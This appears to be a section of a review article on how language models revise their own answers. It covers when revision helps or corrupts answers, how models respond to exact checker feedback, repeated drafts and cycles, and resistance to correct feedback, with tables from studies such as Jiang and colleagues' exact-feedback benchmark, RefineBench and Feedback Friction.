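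Most of these results come from a benchmark of 440 tasks that Wu and colleagues built. GPT-4 generated the tasks, most of them with a planted error of one of the three types that the detector looks for, and GPT-4 also did the revising. CyberCorrect's lead over Chain-of-Verification shrank from 6.2 points to 3.2 on the public MATH and StrategyQA benchmarks. When CyberCorrect used Claude 3.5 instead, it led Chain-of-Verification with GPT-4 by 1.4 and 2.0 points. Both models were old by 2026, and the paper does not test whether the gains persist in newer ones. CyberCorrect also needs 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification. Wu and colleagues describe it as an engineering framework and do not claim to have proved it stable.

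### When to accept a revision

A developer can also keep the revision procedure unchanged and decide when to use it. Zhang studied this choice in 82 combinations of model and task, drawn from 29 open models and the benchmarks BoolQ (reading comprehension), GSM8K (math) and Corr2Cause (causal reasoning). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations.

Two of Zhang's cases show how much the starting accuracy matters. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 of 1,089 wrong answers and corrupted 44 of 230 right ones. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of 349 wrong answers and corrupted 159 of 2,921 right ones. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the smaller model corrupted 19% of its right answers, compared with 5% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started with few right answers, while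 the larger model's fell by 1.1 points.

In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five prompts asking them to reconsider their answers lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more corruptions than corrections.

Zhang then trained gates, small classifiers that decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. They use signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has a valid format. A gate helps by raising the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate. If a gate sends 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers for revision, and within each group its choice is unrelated to how the revision turns out, a correction rate of 0.20 falls to 0.16 and a corruption rate of 0.05 falls to 0.01. The break-even accuracy then rises from 80% to 94%.

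| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

Only the second gate clearly beat both simple policies. The first added little to the gain from revision, the third gave up a gain of almost 28 points, and the fourth prevented most of a large loss of accuracy but still did worse than leaving every answer alone. When Zhang chose one of the three policies for each combination, accuracy was still lower than that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm in every case that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the gate.

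All these comparisons give spoiled and repaired answers equal weight. Zhang gives a more general rule that weights a spoiled answer λ times as heavily as a repaired one, but tests only the case where λ is 1. If there is no penalty for the extra computation, revision is worthwhile when c/γ > λ · p/(1 − p). With a correction rate of 0.20, a corruption rate of 0.05 and a λ of 3, revision is worthwhile only for a model that is right less than 57% of the time, compared with 80% when λ is 1.

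## Language models given exact feedback: measured responses and repeated outputs

A model that revises its own answer without help can fail because it does not notice an error, or because it notices the error and edits badly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out the first cause by replacing the model's judgement with a program that checks each draft and reports every remaining fault. Any failure then comes from the model's response to the feedback.

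### Nineteen models and an exact checker

Jiang and colleagues used 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- Exact-length tasks require a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and the inclusion of a few given words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to stand at set positions or to end sentences.
- Compositional tasks require a set number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

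After a failed draft, the model receives the program's full report. For an exact-length task, the report lists the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing phrases. The loop stops at the first draft that meets every requirement, or after eight revisions. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of final results |
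|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
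| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

For the two strongest models, exact feedback was nearly always enough. Among the other models, neither size nor age predicted the ranking well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did better on average than the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

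The chance of finishing an exact-length task also changed from round to round, whereas the previous section assumed a constant correction rate. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 29% of the tasks still unsolved in the first revision and 75% in the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 9% to 26% over the same rounds but was back at 9% by the eighth, probably because the hardest tasks remained. Qwen3 14B never finished more than 5% in a round.

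Better first drafts cannot explain Llama 3.1 8B's advantage. When the researchers gave different models the same first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks, Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six comparisons. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76.2% of tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%.

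The conversation format can affect results almost as much as the choice of model. Each model in this comparison used its own chat format. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the exact-length tasks in plain text instead, its success rate fell from 79.0% to 47.7%.

### From a requested change to a correction gain

With word counts, researchers can measure a model's response much as an engineer would in a step test. The researchers took a fixed draft and changed only the target, so that the feedback called for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. They let the model revise once and counted the words again. The median change for each request gives the model's response curve.

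The correction gain of an edit is the actual change divided by the requested change. Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100. A model that cuts 12 words has a gain of 0.6 and leaves the draft 8 words too long. If it cuts 30, the gain is 1.5 and the draft is 10 words too short. If it adds 5, the gain is −0.25 and the error grows from 20 to 25. As in the scalar loop, an edit reduces the error only if its gain is between 0 and 2.

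A model's gain can vary with the size and direction of the request. For example, a model might cut half the requested words when asked to cut ten or more, and none when asked to cut fewer. If it started 40 words over the target, its errors would be 40, 20, 10, 5, 5 and 5. This loop is stable but never succeeds, because success requires an error of exactly zero, which takes a final edit with a gain of exactly 1.

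The next table sorts edits by gain for two models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The shares are calculated from the rates Jiang and colleagues report for 48 texts.

| Model | Below 0 (wrong direction) | 0 (same word count) | Above 0, up to 2 | Above 2 (error grows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 23% | 46% | 3% | 28% |
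| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 4% | 6% | 73% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B, before tuning | 25% | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B, after tuning | 3% | 50% | 36% | 11% |

Before tuning, both models barely responded to a range of requests for cuts. Tuning largely removed this dead zone in Llama. It made Qwen's edits less harmful, but partly because Qwen left the word count unchanged more often.

Other models failed in different ways. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Within the Qwen3 series, larger models did not consistently come closer to the requested change.

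Gemma 2 9B's median edits were fairly close to the requested size, both when adding and when cutting words, yet it finished only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. A median doesn't show how much individual edits vary. If a model asked to cut 20 words cuts 15 half the time and 25 the other half, its median cut is 20 words, but every edit misses the target by 5.

Jiang and colleagues estimated the curves on 24 texts and measured them again on the 48 others. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.85 for all ten models tested, which shows that the models respond consistently to new texts. A model can respond consistently without responding well, as Qwen3 30B-A3B did when it mostly ignored the requests but had a perfect correlation.

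The curves were less useful for predicting edits in full runs of up to eight revisions. Predictions from a model's own curve were off by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all models, and most of that improvement came from two of the nine models compared. For six of the nine, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. One likely reason is that in a full run the model's input also includes its earlier drafts and the reports on them, which the single-revision test leaves out.

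A model can also contain information about an error without acting on it. A simple classifier trained on the untuned Llama model's internal activations correctly classified drafts as too long or too short in 90% of new cases, but only 31% of the model's own edits went in the right direction.

### Drafts that come back

Most failed runs produced exactly the same draft more than once. Jiang and colleagues count a run as ending in a fixed point if its last three drafts are identical. They count it as ending in a cycle if the same sequence of two, three or four drafts appears twice in a row at the end.

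| Tasks | Failed runs | With a repeated draft | Ending in a fixed point | Ending in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% | 8.2% |

In these loops, the sensor keeps reporting the error correctly, but the model stops adjusting its output. This differs from the first section's example, where the loop settles on the wrong value because an inaccurate sensor reports no error. An integral controller would increase its correction the longer an error lasted, but these models often return the same text each time they receive the same error report.

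Giving failed runs more rounds rarely helped. Of 144 failed runs continued to as many as 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. At the end, 113 were still failing, and 19 had reached the limit on conversation length.

Repeated outputs also predict later failure. Jiang and colleagues examined 6,274 exact-length runs that were still unsolved after the fourth revision and counted how many succeeded in the next four revisions. After adjusting for the model, the current error, missing phrases and the earlier edits, they found that the odds of success for a run made up entirely of repeats were about 5% of the odds for a run with none. If a run without repeats had a 30% chance of success, an otherwise similar run made up entirely of repeats would have a chance of about 2%.

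### Clearing the conversation

A hard task or an unresponsive model could cause both repetition and failure, and the adjustment accounts only for factors the researchers measured, so this association does not show that repetition causes failure. They therefore ran an experiment on drafts that had already recurred. The model continued from each draft twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the checker's report. Any systematic difference between the two continuations must come from the earlier conversation.

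The main comparison used 83 drafts by Llama 3.1 8B that were too long and 120 by GLM-4 9B that were too short. The table gives the change in percentage points after clearing the history.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

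The earlier conversation clearly affected the next edit. But Llama's successes rose only from 9 to 18 of 83, and GLM's from 4 to 10 of 120. Llama's increase could be due to chance (p = 0.064, exact test). Most runs failed even after the model had stopped repeating itself, so repetition was at most part of the problem.

The effect of clearing the history on the next edit also varied widely. In tests of three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, with 868 recurring drafts, clearing the history changed the share of new drafts by between −61 and +36 points. The success rate changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the ninth had only 11 drafts. Some of the negative effects occur because, when a model's first revision repeats its first draft, clearing the history recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. The model repeated the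 draft again in 199 of 209 such cases.

A developer can therefore use repetition as a signal to stop, but clearing the conversation helps only a little. Handing the draft to a different model might work better, since Llama revised GLM's drafts well, but the researchers did not test this on drafts that were already stuck.

Earlier attempts can also contain useful information. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary made little difference on coding tasks but lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

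A model's response to an error can depend on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* measured this blind spot by planting the same error in a user's message and in the model's own answer. Models corrected it far more often in the user's message. The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When the researchers moved those errors into the user's message, models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

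### Polishing without a target

A revision loop can also run without a checker or a target. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times in a row. In each round, the model saw only the title and the latest version. The researchers measured the size of each edit as the edit distance between successive versions (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions), divided by the length of the longer one. At the default setting for randomness, the average edit closely followed

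Δ(t) = 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where *t* is 0 for the first edit. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round. By this formula, the first edit changes 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the fifth 0.8%. The last term is a floor, since the model keeps changing about 0.7% of the text, mostly punctuation and small matters of wording.

Because of this floor, Wu and colleagues define a soft fixed point as two successive rounds in which the edit is below 2% and the word count changes by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts reached one, usually within the first few rounds. With randomness set to its minimum, every abstract also came back completely unchanged in at least one round, yet four changed in the tenth round. Once a fully deterministic model returns an abstract unchanged, it will do the same in every later round, so some randomness must have remained.

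This decay resembles a contraction, but each abstract settled on its own version, so there are many fixed points instead of one. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model would undo small changes to a finished abstract, so these versions may not be stable.

Small edits also don't show that the text has improved. A program that copies its input reaches a fixed point immediately, and a model that introduces a mistake in the first round and never corrects it would produce the same kind of curve. Most failures in the exact-feedback test ended in fixed points too. The prompt also told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences unchanged, which encourages settling.

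The evidence for improvement comes from a separate test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash, another language model, compared three versions of each of ten abstracts. It rated the last version best every time and classified the meaning as preserved. This provides some support, but the sample is small, no human expert took part, and language models may share a bias toward a certain style.

Repeated rewriting can also end in a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked older models, including GPT-4o, to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Choosing a different prompt each round or switching between four models did not break the pattern. The texts may have alternated instead of settling on one wording because paraphrasing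 requires a change every time.

Wang and colleagues also report a high periodicity score of 0.86 for repeated polishing. The score is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so the score alone cannot distinguish a cycle from a fixed point.

### Resistance to correct feedback

Word counts are an unusual target, and language models are known to count poorly. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with the full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

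Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. The researchers sorted the questions that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the dataset, the model had failed to use clear and accurate feedback in 63% to 100% of these cases. In most of the remaining cases, the feedback was poor.

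The cause of this resistance to feedback remains unclear. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject predicted it, and different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results for large models. Its 1,000 problems include law and humanities essays. Each problem has a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. The table shows pass rates before revision and after four revisions.

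| Model | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised after hearing which points failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The two studies' results probably differ because their feedback reveals different amounts of the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, the model still had to work out a hidden answer, while a failed checklist point can state much of what the answer should contain. When Lee and colleagues disclosed only half of the points, models fixed those and continued to struggle with the rest. Llama 3.1 8B, the best small model at hitting a word count, did poorly with checklist feedback, so a model that responds well to one kind of feedback may not respond well to another.

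Yen and colleagues tested detailed feedback on reasoning tasks with several requirements each. Models repaired 73.8% of the requirements they had failed when critics had the grading criteria, but only 36.8% when critics did not, about the same as starting again without feedback (36.5%). *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a text-based game, where feedback that gave the location of an error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives worked much better than a raw error message.

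Feedback from users also helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), it raised the share of problems that a large model fixed from 70% to 89%. It helped a weaker, smaller model more, raising its share from 26% to 53%.

Specific feedback can still fail if the model does not act on it. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions, and it rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. Revisions that addressed all of the feedback still often failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. On coding tasks, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash were exact copies of the failed attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code.

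Ordinary benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model uses feedback. Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how much models gained from four more independent attempts and how much they gained from four revisions with feedback. They then simulated a developer using ten test problems to choose among four models for a coding loop. When the developer chose by three attempts with feedback, the chosen model solved 96.8% of new problems with feedback, compared with 70.8% when the developer chose by five independent attempts. Testing with feedback also cost less.

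### What an exact checker leaves out

A checker gives exact feedback only on the requirements it covers. In the exact-length tasks, a text passes if it has the right number of words and contains the required phrases, 95% of which are single words. A model could therefore reach the target length with padding or nonsense and still pass.

Jiang and colleagues applied further requirements to the finished texts of two models. Llama 3.1 70B had succeeded on 88.1% of exact-length tasks. Its success rate would be 85.2% if its drafts also had to keep every name and other specific entity, and 42.1% if, in addition, they had to show no increase in contradictions between neighbouring sentences, as measured by another model. The last condition is strict because even a tiny increase counts as a failure, but the result suggests that many drafts became less coherent in reaching the right length.

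Many requests to language models, such as making an essay more persuasive or explaining something to a child, have no exact checker. A developer must then use a human or another model as the sensor, and if the loop fails, either the feedback or the response could again be at fault. A test with exact feedback can still rule out some models beforehand, because a model that leaves a draft unchanged when told exactly which words are missing is unlikely to do better with vaguer advice.
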